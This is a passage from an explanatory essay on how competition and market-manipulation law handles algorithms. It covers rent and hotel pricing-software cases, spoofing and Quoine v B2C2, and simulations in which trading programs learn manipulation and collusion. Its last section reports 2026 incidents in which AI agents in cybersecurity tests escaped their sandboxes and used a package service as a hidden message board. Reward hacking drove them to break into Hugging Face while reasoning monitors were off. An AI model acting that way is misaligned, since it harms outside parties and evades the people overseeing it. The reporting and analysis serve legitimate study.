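The government has since proposed settlements with two more property managers, Willow Bridge in July 2026 and Pinnacle in September. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* on Willow Bridge (2026) describes restrictions on both the software the company builds and the software it rents. Willow Bridge could not pool private data from different owners, even if all are its clients. Both companies would also have to stay out of RealPage's user meetings. Multifamily Dive lists five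 companies that had already settled when the government announced the Pinnacle agreement, and names Camden Property Trust as one that had not.

In July 2026 a judge in Tennessee allowed the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia to seek civil fines and court orders, but not damages, against RealPage and landlords (Koenig, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, 2026). Renters had already reached settlements.

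### The same hotel software in two courts

Two federal appeals courts have considered pricing software from Cendyn. The software forecasts demand for hotel rooms and recommends prices, which hotels can have sent straight to their booking systems. Guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued Cendyn and groups of hotels, alleging that the software had helped the hotels keep prices high.

The Las Vegas hotel guests lost their appeal in August 2025, when the Ninth Circuit decided *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (full text on FindLaw). They had originally alleged that the hotels agreed among themselves to use Cendyn's pricing software and follow its recommendations. The trial court found too little evidence of such an agreement in their complaint, and they abandoned that claim on appeal. There they argued that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn had together raised prices and so restrained trade.

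The Ninth Circuit replied that a software licence did not limit how a hotel competed for guests. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm. Several hotels might learn from the same firm that guests want to sleep late, and all might start charging for a later check-out, but each would still want to attract the others' customers. An agreement among the hotels to follow the firm's advice would remove that incentive.

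In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, guests of Atlantic City hotels alleged that there was an agreement among the hotels and that the pricing software combined the hotels' private data. According to the complaint, each hotel continuously supplied its current prices and occupancy and received recommendations based partly on its competitors' data, knowing that its competitors were doing the same. The trial court dismissed the case for lack of a "rim", an agreement connecting the hotels, but the Third Circuit reversed that decision on 29 July 2026 and sent the case back.

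| | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among hotels | Guests abandoned this claim on appeal | Guests alleged it |
| Use of competitors' private data | Guests did not allege it | Guests alleged it |
| Recommendations accepted | 90%, from Cendyn's marketing | 90%, also attributed to Cendyn |
| Overriding a recommendation | Staff needed permission | Staff needed permission, and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they did it |
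| Result on appeal | Dismissal stands | Case continues |

The hotels pointed out that they could reject any recommendation. The Third Circuit answered that competitors can fix prices even if they do not always stick to them. The guests alleged that Cendyn told hotels to override the program only in cases of "need and extreme circumstances", and the court thought that such obstacles to overriding it strengthened the inference of an agreement. The Ninth Circuit also accepted that optional recommendations would not protect hotels that had agreed to follow them. Without such an agreement, it thought that hotels might have an innocent reason to accept recommendations often, such as trusting the software or finding it convenient.

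The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Cendyn used it to advertise the software to customers, and the record in *Gibson* did not show how often the Las Vegas hotels themselves had accepted recommendations. Even from a reliable figure, a court could not tell whether a hotel was following good advice or keeping a promise to its competitors.

The guests' price figures also need careful reading. Between 2017 and 2019, occupancy at the Atlantic City hotels allegedly fell by 8% while room revenue rose by about 22%. If the number of available rooms had stayed the same, revenue per occupied room would have risen by about a third. But one of the hotels, Hard Rock, opened in 2018. If the totals include it, its rooms could account for part of both changes. Average daily rates at the other hotels also rose, by roughly $15 to $60, so the new rooms cannot be the whole explanation.

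The court found this pattern suspicious because casino hotels have an unusual reason to fill their rooms. In 2017 casinos brought in about 72% of the industry's revenue in Atlantic City, while rooms brought in 11%. A hotel with empty rooms could cut its prices and earn the money back from gambling, but it would have less to gain if its competitors cut their prices too. A former Cendyn executive had publicly encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". The Third Circuit said it could think of no explanation for the high prices other than collusion.

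That conclusion seems too strong. The software may have shown each hotel separately that it had been charging too little, or that some of the guests it attracted with cheap rooms gambled less than it had assumed. In *Gibson*, the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument about falling occupancy, saying that a firm may lawfully pursue profit rather than revenue. But the guests do not have to disprove these explanations yet. Both cases concerned motions to dismiss, in which a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they plausibly amount to a violation.

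The Third Circuit also borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, who suggested replacing the algorithm with "a guy named Bob". If Bob could not lawfully collect every competitor's confidential pricing information and tell them all what to charge, a program probably could not do so either. The test works well for a shared program that pools private data, but programs that learn separately have no common intermediary and read only each other's public prices.

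The two courts' holdings do not conflict. The Ninth Circuit said that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared confidential information among the hotels, and that an agreement to follow the recommendations would be illegal. The Third Circuit accepted that competitors may use the same software independently. Much of the difference comes from what the guests alleged, and the two complaints may describe the same software differently.

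*Gibson* and *Cornish-Adebiyi* are still in some tension. The trial court in *Cornish-Adebiyi* had wanted more detail about how the program combined the hotels' data, partly because it relied on the trial court's ruling in *Gibson*. The Third Circuit thought this unfair, since outsiders cannot explain secret software before they have a right to inspect it. It was also more willing to infer an agreement from widespread acceptance of the recommendations. The Supreme Court refused to hear *Gibson* in April 2026, three months before the Third Circuit ruled, but such a refusal does not endorse the lower court's decision.

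The Atlantic City guests now have to find evidence that the software pooled the data and that the hotels understood this. Evidence of how the software works can decide such a case. In 2025, a California state court gave judgment for Yardi, which also sells rent-setting software, after evidence about its code showed that the software did not use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents.

### New laws in California and New York

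California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, amends the state's main competition statute. It covers any *common pricing algorithm*, defined as a method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to recommend or influence prices. The definition is not limited to private data, so two shops that give the same language model each other's advertised prices might both be using a common pricing algorithm.

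Using a common pricing algorithm is not illegal by itself. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, which was probably illegal already. It adds a ban on coercing someone to adopt a recommended price. A supplier could break this ban without any agreement among its customers, but the law does not define coercion. If Cendyn had scored hotels in California on how often they overrode its prices, lawyers could argue about whether this was coercion or just unwelcome feedback.

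AB 325 also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get past a motion to dismiss under California law. They must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but they don't have to allege facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the competitors acted independently. They must still prove a conspiracy at trial, and AB 325 does not make recklessness enough for liability.

A New York law on residential rents that took effect in December 2025 covers software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting information such as rents or occupancy from two or more landlords, processing it, and recommending rents or other lease terms. A supplier can be liable if it knowingly or with reckless disregard facilitates an agreement among landlords not to compete, for instance by operating such software. The law applies the same mental standard to landlords who set rents using the software's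 recommendations.

Suppose a landlord suspects that her software combines private data from competing buildings, but she chooses not to ask and follows its recommendations. A plaintiff suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act would have to show that she had joined a common scheme. Under the New York law, it may be enough to show that she disregarded an obvious risk that the software was coordinating rents. A landlord who had never considered how the software worked would have a better defence if courts require awareness of the risk, as the *Model Penal Code* does. That defence will become less believable as cases like RealPage's receive publicity.

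The standard removes much of the difficulty of proving what landlords promised one another, but it covers only rented homes and software with a coordinating function. It is less clear whether the law covers a program that a landlord builds for her own use and that reads competitors' advertised rents. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it restricts free speech by forbidding even advice based on public information.

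### Banning certain pricing rules

To cover programs that learn high prices without a shared supplier, the law would need a test that does not depend on what people agreed. Harrington proposed one in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018). He argues that courts look for communication between people partly because they cannot directly observe a person's pricing strategy, such as a manager's plan to punish a competitor for cutting prices. A program's strategy is in its code, and even if nobody can read the code, an investigator can feed the program different market conditions and record the prices it sets.

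He would therefore make certain pricing rules illegal in themselves. To choose them, researchers would let programs learn in simulated markets and compare those that arrived at high prices with those that arrived at competitive ones. They would look for features that appeared mainly in the high-price programs, then prevent new programs from using these features and check whether prices fell. One candidate might be a rule that responds to a price cut with several days of even lower prices and then returns to the old price. The programs in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues behaved roughly like this.

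Such a ban answers part of Turner's objection. It is unrealistic to ask a manager to forget how her competitors will react, but an engineer can remove a rule from a program, or train the program without the information the rule requires. Firms could also test their programs before launch. A court could hold an owner liable without deciding whether the program intended anything or finding that the owner had made an agreement.

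A punishing pricing rule and a competitive one can produce the same behaviour. A petrol station that wants to keep its customers will cut its price when a competitor does, and may raise it again if the competitor does. An investigator who saw only these changes could not tell whether the station was punishing the competitor or responding to the market. A ban on every response to a price cut would protect whichever firm cut first, but it would also stop its competitors from offering customers the same low price.

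Testing the program in many situations would help, because it might show that a punishment is harsher or lasts longer than the station's immediate interests justify. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much harsher it must be. The simulation results also might not hold in real markets, since small changes in information or learning method had large effects in the experiments.

A simpler rule would forbid programs from using competitors' prices at all. Brown and MacKay discuss this rule in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) and show that programs can keep prices high even without collusion by reacting quickly to competitors. The rule would be easier to enforce than a ban on punishment. But it would stop a shop from automatically matching a competitor's lower price, and a program could still learn about competitors indirectly from its own sales.

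### Auditing what a program earned

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose that an auditor examine the seller's records rather than look for threats or read code. The auditor would check whether the program had missed easy opportunities to earn more, given the prices its competitors actually charged. Missed opportunities would be evidence that the program is keeping prices high, because a competitive seller should take them.

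The measure is called *calibrated regret*. For each price that the program used, the auditor takes all the days on which it charged that price and finds the single alternative price that would have been most profitable on those days. She adds up the missed profit and divides by the total number of days:

R = (1 ÷ T) × Σₚ [best profit with one price on the days it charged p − actual profit on those days]

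Here T is the total number of days, and Σₚ means adding the results for every price p. Suppose a petrol station charges a high price on 80 days out of 100 and earns $100 on each of them. If it had undercut its competitor on those days and the competitor's prices had stayed the same, it would have earned $120 a day. On the other 20 days it charges a low price, and no other price would have earned more. Its regret is (80 × $20 + 20 × $0) ÷ 100, or $16 a day. If the regulator allows $2 a day for ordinary mistakes, the station fails the test.

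The audit can also detect high prices that do not depend on threats. In the earlier example of two download websites, the site that priced at random earned about $2.40 a day. Because its competitor had settled on $9.99, the site could have earned $9.98 a day by always charging $9.98. Its regret is therefore about $7.58 a day. A ban on punishing rules would not cover this site, because it never punishes its competitor.

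The auditor needs to estimate what the seller would have earned at prices it did not charge. In the method that Hartline and colleagues propose, she can do this only if the program tries a range of prices often enough. She may also not know the seller's costs. A high price looks reasonable if the seller's costs are high, so under this method the seller passes if any plausible cost would make its behaviour look competitive. This protects honest sellers with high costs, but it also lets some colluding sellers pass.

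The main objection to the audit is that it treats a competitor's prices as fixed. The owner of the petrol station might reply that she could not have earned the extra $20 a day, because her competitor would have matched any cut within the hour. She would be right, and a human owner may lawfully keep her price high for that reason. The audit would therefore forbid a program from doing what the law allows a person to do. It could also fail a program that has merely learned badly.

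Legislators could defend treating programs more strictly than people. Competition law allows silent coordination partly because it is hard for people to sustain and hard for courts to forbid, and both reasons are weaker for programs. But failing the audit would show only that a program did not compete, not that its owner wanted high prices or knew about them. An order to retrain the program or give up the extra profit would fit that evidence better than a criminal conviction. If the owner kept running the program after learning that it had failed, a regulator would have a much stronger case for a penalty.

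## Market manipulation by trading programs

Competition law mostly depends on agreements between firms. A single firm can break the law against market manipulation, but the American offence of spoofing depends on what a person intended. That is a problem for a prosecutor if a trading program arrived at the manipulation by searching for a strategy.

### Spoofing and the conviction of Michael Coscia

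Congress made spoofing a crime in 2010. The statute covers futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date, and it forbids bids and offers made "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The prosecutor must show that the trader had this intent when placing the orders, but does not have to show that the orders moved the market.

Michael Coscia was the first person a jury convicted of spoofing. The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the appeal decision that upheld his conviction, describes one round of his trading in copper futures. He wanted to sell five contracts at 32,755, which was above the market price. His software placed large orders to buy at 32,740, then 32,745, then 32,750. Other traders saw what looked like rising demand, and he sold his five contracts. The software then did the reverse, placing a small order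 to buy at 32,750 and large orders to sell a total of 184 contracts, until the price dropped and he could buy. Then it cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second and gained him the smallest price step the exchange allowed. Over about ten weeks in 2011, he placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4m.

Coscia argued that his large orders were real, since anyone could accept them while they were open, and some traders did. He also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so his cancellations were not unusual. The Seventh Circuit replied that a lawful trader cancels because of something that happens after she places the order, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders to trade.

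The most direct evidence of this came from Jeremiah Park, who wrote Coscia's software. Park testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump [the] market". Park therefore designed the large orders to avoid trading. The software cancelled them after a few milliseconds, or when someone accepted part of one, or when the small order on the other side had gone through.

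The trading records fitted this account. On the Chicago exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders were filled, but only 0.08% of his large ones. Other high-frequency traders left 65% of their large orders open for more than a second, compared with 0.57% of his. The court said that no single piece of evidence necessarily proves spoofing, but the jury could infer his intent from all of it together. The trial judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

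In an earlier interview under oath, regulators had asked Coscia why only the large orders had these cancellation rules. "That's just how it was programmed," he said. This was a poor answer because he had commissioned the program himself, but the same answer would be true in version C of the trading firm example.

### If a search had found the same program

Suppose the trading firm's search had produced an exact copy of Coscia's software, and that the firm traded futures rather than shares, so that the same statute applied. Its trading records would look the same as his. Investigators could run the program in a simulator and find that it cancelled a large order as soon as anyone began to accept it. The counterfactual test of intent would show that the cancellations were part of how it made money.

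The prosecutor would still lack anything like Park's testimony, because nobody at the firm had asked for a decoy. In version A, the prosecutor would rely instead on the objective that rewards the pattern. In version B, the engineer knew that the program would cancel its large orders. But the Seventh Circuit describes the offence as one of "specific intent", so the prosecutor would have to persuade the court of the earlier argument that she adopted the fake orders as her means.

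In version C nobody had the necessary intention, and recklessness is not enough. In its guidance on the statute, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, states that reckless trading "will not constitute a 'spoofing' violation". Byrd quotes this statement and infers that spoofing that a learning program discovers by itself may not currently be a violation. The same applies to version D.

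A jury could also find intent where there was none. Coscia's fill rates were evidence of what he wanted because he had commissioned the software that produced them. Identical rates at the trading firm would instead be evidence of what the search rewarded. Jurors may miss this difference if they have just heard an expert explain that honest traders never produce such numbers, particularly if the firm kept the money.

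### Rules that ask for less than intent

The CFTC has a broader rule against fraud, Rule 180.1, from 2011. It forbids anyone to "intentionally or recklessly" use a manipulative or deceptive device in connection with futures, swaps or commodities. The CFTC took its definition of recklessness from earlier case law. To be reckless, conduct must depart so far from ordinary care that it is very difficult to believe the person was unaware of what she was doing.

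In 2013 the CFTC used the rule against JPMorgan. The bank's traders had a large position whose value depended on the price of certain credit derivatives, and on the last day of a month they sold more than $7bn of them. The CFTC found that they had recklessly disregarded the principle that prices should reflect genuine supply and demand, and the bank paid $100m to settle. So the rule can apply to people who did not place fake orders. But JPMorgan's traders knew what they were selling, whereas the engineer in version C does not know about the fake orders.

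If she had read that such programs learn to spoof, she was probably reckless under the *Model Penal Code*, and a regulator would have a reasonable case against her under Rule 180.1. If she had never heard of the problem, the regulator would have to argue that the danger was too obvious for her to miss. For shares, most American courts also accept recklessness under the general securities fraud rule, on which the CFTC modelled Rule 180.1.

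European law defines manipulation mainly by an order's actual or likely effect. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, an order is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it secures, or is likely to secure, the price at an abnormal or artificial level. The Regulation expressly mentions algorithmic trading and the cancellation of orders. A trader has a defence if she shows that she had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator has accepted.

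The trading firm's orders gave the same false signal in all four versions, so the prohibition covers all four. Regulators can order a firm to stop and to give up its profits, and the maximum fine for a company must be at least €15m or 15% of its annual turnover. But member states may require fault before they impose a fine. German law, for instance, requires intention or gross carelessness, so the firm in version D would not be fined. Under a separate directive, member states need to treat manipulation as a crime only when it is serious and intentional.

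Other rules require firms to take precautions. Under the market access rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, a broker that sends orders to an exchange, for itself or for customers, must have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, limit financial risk and ensure compliance with the law.

The SEC first enforced the rule after an accident at Knight Capital, one of the largest American stock traders. In the summer of 2012 a technician installed new order-routing software on seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the eighth. On 1 August the new settings activated an old, unused function on that server, and it began sending orders without registering that earlier ones had already traded. Within 45 minutes Knight had sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 from its customers, and it lost more than $460m. Before the market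 opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Nobody at Knight had intended this, and the SEC did not have to show intent. It fined the firm $12m in 2013 for inadequate controls, including its failure to require a second technician to check the installation.

EU law is more specific. Firms that trade by algorithm must test their systems and have effective controls to ensure that nobody can use them for market abuse. The CFTC proposed comparable duties for automated futures traders in 2015 but withdrew the proposal in 2020.

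| Rule | What the authority must show | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|---|
| US spoofing statute | A person intended to cancel when the order went in | Not covered | Not covered |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Intentional or reckless deception | Arguable if the engineer knew of the risk | Not covered |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation | The order gave, or was likely to give, a false signal | Covered | Covered, but perhaps without a fine |
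| SEC market access rule | A broker's controls were not reasonably designed | Probably covered | Not covered if the controls were reasonable |

The last row depends on who the broker is. If the trading firm reaches the exchange through another firm's connection, the American duty falls on that firm as the broker, which sees the orders but had no part in choosing the program. The broker can see that a customer cancels 98% of its large orders, but by Coscia's own figure that rate is normal for high-frequency traders, so the broker would have to compare large orders with small ones, as the experts at his trial did.

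### Whose knowledge counts in Quoine v B2C2

Courts have also had to decide what a trading program's owner knew when the program made a contract. The leading decision is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of its market-making trades. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update its quoting program, so the program stopped placing new orders. The existing orders ran down over the next six days.

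B2C2 traded on Quoine's exchange with a program that its director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost alone. The program normally calculated its prices from other traders' orders. For times when there were too few orders, Boonen had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, when the market rate was about 0.04. When the orders ran out, Quoine's system wrongly classed two customers as unable to repay their loans and bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, instead of the roughly 12 bitcoin it would have received at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

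Quoine's main defence was *unilateral mistake*, a doctrine that can undo a contract if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. But no one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they took place, because they happened around midnight. The court therefore asked whether Boonen, the programmer, knew or should have known when he wrote the program that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

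The relevant knowledge is that of the programmer and of whoever is running the program, at any time from the programming until the program makes the contract. If Boonen had noticed the thinning orders on 18 April and left his program on to profit from them, his knowledge would have counted, but he had not noticed. The trial judge had accepted that he chose the fallback price mainly to keep the program working and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and the majority saw no reason to disagree. B2C2 won, and the majority thought the defence also failed because the two customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contract.

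Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge sitting in Singapore, dissented. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if she had known what was happening. The answer was clear, because when Boonen saw the trades at 6.15 the next morning, he emailed Quoine under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought it unjust for B2C2 to keep a windfall it had immediately recognised as the result of an error. The majority called this approach artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade without anyone checking the trades before they went through.

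The majority's reasoning depends on B2C2's program being *deterministic*. The court uses this word to mean both that a program always gives the same output for the same input and that it does only what its programmer told it to do, as if these were the same thing. Both were true of Boonen's program, so one could trace the 10-bitcoin price to the person who typed it in and ask him why he chose it.

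A program that has learned can fit one of the two descriptions but not the other. If the trading firm stops its program's training before launch, the program may well respond identically every time to identical market conditions, which makes it deterministic in the first sense. But nobody told it to place fake orders, and its programmer can't usefully explain why it does. The law article *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses unilateral mistake where the programs are not deterministic and no human is involved in their decisions. The trading firm's example suggests that the law should distinguish between behaviour that a person chose and behaviour that a search found, rather than between deterministic and non-deterministic programs.

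The rule about timing is easier to apply here. If someone at the firm sees the order records in the second month and leaves the program running, the firm has the relevant knowledge for every later trade, whoever or whatever designed the strategy. Mance's test is broader because it depends on what a trader would have understood had she been watching, and it could apply in version D. But he proposed it for deciding when a windfall should be returned, and it would be much harder to defend as a ground for punishment.

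### Manipulation that programs discover in simulated markets

How often these legal questions arise depends on whether learning programs find manipulative strategies on their own. In early experiments, the researchers supplied the strategy. *Learning Unfair Trading*, by Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), modelled spoofing with reinforcement learning, but, as Tsaknaki and colleagues point out, the program had a ready-made spoofing action and learned only when to use it. Byrd's program had to assemble spoofing from ordinary actions such as bidding and cancelling. In a 2020 study by Takanobu Mizuta, a search procedure that imitates natural selection found the *pump-and-dump*, another classic scheme, in which a trader drives up the price by buying and then sells at the top.

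Tsaknaki and colleagues' program also learned to pump and dump. It traded in 21 steps and had to finish with no shares. After 500 practice runs, it had settled on buying for 20 steps and selling everything in the last one. This works because of how their simulated market responds to orders. The lasting effect of an order on the price grows far more slowly than the order's size:

price change = θ × (size of order)^δ

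Here θ is a constant and δ is 0.1, so an order 20 times as large moves the price only about 1.35 times as far. Twenty small purchases raise the price by 20 units, while a single sale of the same total lowers it by only about 1.35 units. The program gains as long as its orders are small enough to keep trading costs down.

Tsaknaki and colleagues tested the program at a realistic level of volatility, taken from Microsoft's share price in April 2018. Its profits over 1,000 test runs could not be distinguished from luck, and neither could those of a strategy they had calculated with full knowledge of the market. The program succeeded only when volatility was lower.

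Programs can also learn to manipulate a benchmark, a published price that contracts use to calculate payments. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2023), Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Michael Wellman gave a trading program contracts whose value depended on a benchmark. The program learned to give up some of its trading profit to move the benchmark, because the contracts gained more than the trades lost.

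A trader can pump a price or move a benchmark in this way without placing any order they intend to cancel, so the spoofing statute would not apply even to a person who did it deliberately. A prosecutor would have to use other rules on manipulation, which also depend on state of mind. The EU's test of an artificial price fits better, but it still requires some idea of what the price would otherwise have been, which the researchers can get from their simulator but a regulator has to estimate.

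### Two routes to collusion among traders

Learning programs can also harm a market by trading too little. Suppose two traders each learn that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and that every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares. The price rises by $8, so each makes $4 a share, or $16,000. If both hold back and buy 3,000, the price rises by only $6, and each makes $18,000. But if one buys 4,500 while the other still buys 3,000, the first makes $20,250 and the second $13,500. Holding back is therefore more profitable than competing only if something stops either trader from buying more.

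Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put two programs in this position. Both used Q-learning, the method from the pricing experiments. In each round, they received the asset's true value and chose one of 15 order sizes. They stored only the previous round's price and value. Other simulated traders bought and sold at random, which made prices noisy, and a market maker set the price. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and continued every run until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds. This took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds, depending on the experiment.

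With little noise, the programs' profits were about 10% above the competitive level. They averaged about 0.75 on the same kind of profit scale as in the pricing experiments, where 1 is a perfect cartel. The percentage gain is small because even a perfect cartel of two earns only an eighth more than two competitors do, as in the example.

In these quiet markets, the programs held back because they had learned to punish aggressive trading. Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected order from the random traders to move the price. The programs did not react to a tiny disturbance, but after a larger one both traded aggressively for about two rounds and then returned to restraint. Their reaction was about equally strong whether the extra order was 2.5% or 15% of their usual order size. When Dou and colleagues deleted the past price from the programs' memory, the extra profit vanished.

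In noisy markets the programs did not react to disturbances, yet they still earned more than competitors would. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". A large order can lose a lot of money if random traders push the price the wrong way. The program then gives large orders a low score and stops trying them, so the score is never corrected. A lucky result does less damage, because the program repeats the order and its score falls to a realistic level. Over time both programs abandon aggressive strategies for cautious ones and trade too little, as a cartel would.

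More noise makes punishment harder, because a program can no longer tell from the price whether the other has stopped colluding, but it also makes the mistaken caution worse. A regulator who tried to prevent collusion by making prices harder to read could therefore replace collusion based on punishment with collusion based on mistaken caution. Both programs in the experiments used the same learning method, and Dou and colleagues accept that a more advanced program could overturn the result that depends on poor learning.

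Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. He is right that collusion requires an agreement, at least under American price-fixing law. Only the trading programs that learned to punish have anything resembling an aim, as with the pricing programs.

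Manipulation law is no better suited to the problem. Each program places genuine orders that move the price toward the asset's value, and the harm comes from the orders it does not place. Even under the Market Abuse Regulation, whose definition of manipulation does not mention intent, it would be hard to classify a small, genuine purchase as a misleading signal. Other investors still lose money, and prices convey less information than they should.

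According to Dou and colleagues, Gary Gensler said while he chaired the SEC that machines in high-frequency trading were already showing cooperative behaviour without human input. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might collude or manipulate markets without their human managers intending or knowing it.

Trading agents built on language models can also communicate in words. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes experiments by Agrawal and colleagues in simulated auctions, where sellers colluded more when they could message each other. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), regulatory oversight reduced the collusion in these auctions and pressure from an authority figure increased it. Such messages could supply the agreement that is missing between programs that don't communicate. The same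 survey notes that most evidence on how trading agents behave towards one another comes from simulated markets, and that few studies have observed them together in a live one, so nobody yet knows how common this behaviour is.

### Proposals to give up the search for intent

Gina-Gail Fletcher, an American law professor, argues in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021) that the intent requirement encourages people to manipulate markets through algorithms. An algorithm cannot legally form an intention, and discovering the intention of the person behind it is nearly impossible except in blatant cases. She would remove the intent requirement in cases of algorithmic manipulation, make algorithms more transparent, and define which harms lead to liability.

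Under such a rule, the trading firm would be liable in versions C and D as well as A and B. It could not defend itself by saying that the strategy came from a search, and it would have no reason to avoid learning what its program does. But the harm is hard to define. In Byrd's simulation, the main losers from spoofing were fast traders who predict prices from other people's orders. The slower traders, whom the fast ones had apparently been exploiting, did slightly better with spoofing than without it. The spoofer would be liable if harm meant total losses, but might not be if it meant losses to ordinary investors.

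Honest trading also moves prices, and a firm that sells quickly on bad news about a company costs the buyers money. If the definition of harm is too broad, firms that constantly post and cancel orders to quote prices to others may withdraw from the market. The EU's experience with an effect-based definition suggests that this risk is tolerable when the remedy is an order to stop the conduct and give up the profits. Fletcher's argument is weakest for prison sentences, where the intent requirement separates Coscia from an unlucky engineer.

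Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and Siegfried Stiehl similarly argue in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021) that rules based on intent and rules based on causation can both fail when applied to opaque learning programs, because even the firm may be unable to explain why its program did something. In a later chapter, *Regulating AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, they propose regulating a system from its design through its use, with requirements proportionate to its risks.

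This approach would catch the firm in version C before anyone lost money, because a required test would expose the pattern. It would not catch the firm in version D, which passes every test that anyone knows how to set. Tests can also mislead, because a program like Tsaknaki and colleagues' might show no sign of profitable manipulation when tested at the volatility of Microsoft's shares, while the same learning method finds it in a calmer market. Byrd warns that his remedy can inhibit only the behaviour that its detector recognises. A firm would have to keep checking for as long as the program traded. The exchange may be better placed to do that, because it sees everyone's orders and can compare one trader's with the rest.

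## Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

The programs that learned to manipulate markets did so in simulations, but in 2026 AI agents broke into real computer systems. An *AI agent* here is a language model that can run commands on a computer and work towards a goal for hours without further instructions. Two of the companies involved, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published long reports, so we can compare what people asked for with what the agents did.

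### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Each task required an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret answer, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked for "advanced exploitation" and "complex attack paths". The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers without internet access, and could reach only an internal service that supplied software packages.

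The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck escaped through the package service, used it as an improvised message board, and searched outside systems for answers. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 servers there and copied four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, according to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research that Slabe cites.

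The break-in was a form of reward hacking. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They had read online that the test also checked whether an agent had used the intended method, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to try to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so the attacks gained them nothing. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing and exploiting their surroundings, which may have made this behaviour more likely.

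OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its products have. A system that monitors the models' written reasoning and alerts staff to misconduct was not running, and OpenAI believes it would have alerted them more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's standard settings could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

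OpenAI and Axios describe what the company's staff knew at each stage:

- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to agents that were using the message board to move through the network, and decided that the test could continue.
- 5 July: the package service had broken down under the agents' activity. The security team opened an investigation and later rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The leaders of this response did not know about the message board.
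- 8 to 13 July: agents escaped again and broke into Hugging Face.
- 19 to 21 July: another alert led OpenAI to discover the break-in. It began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and made a public announcement.

By this account, nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was happening, but some staff knew that agents were escaping their sandboxes. This is close to version C of the trading firm example, except that OpenAI's staff had seen their own agents misbehave, while the firm's engineer had at most read about other people's programs.

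### The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, and in September the company disclosed a fourth, from January. In each incident, Claude's task was to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a secret. Its instructions said it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but did not say where it could look.

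A misconfiguration in test environments built by an outside company, Irregular, had left the internet connection open. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against misuse to measure what the models could do. Neither company knew about the open connection until July. Anthropic accepts that checking the connections beforehand, or watching the test logs, could have revealed it sooner.

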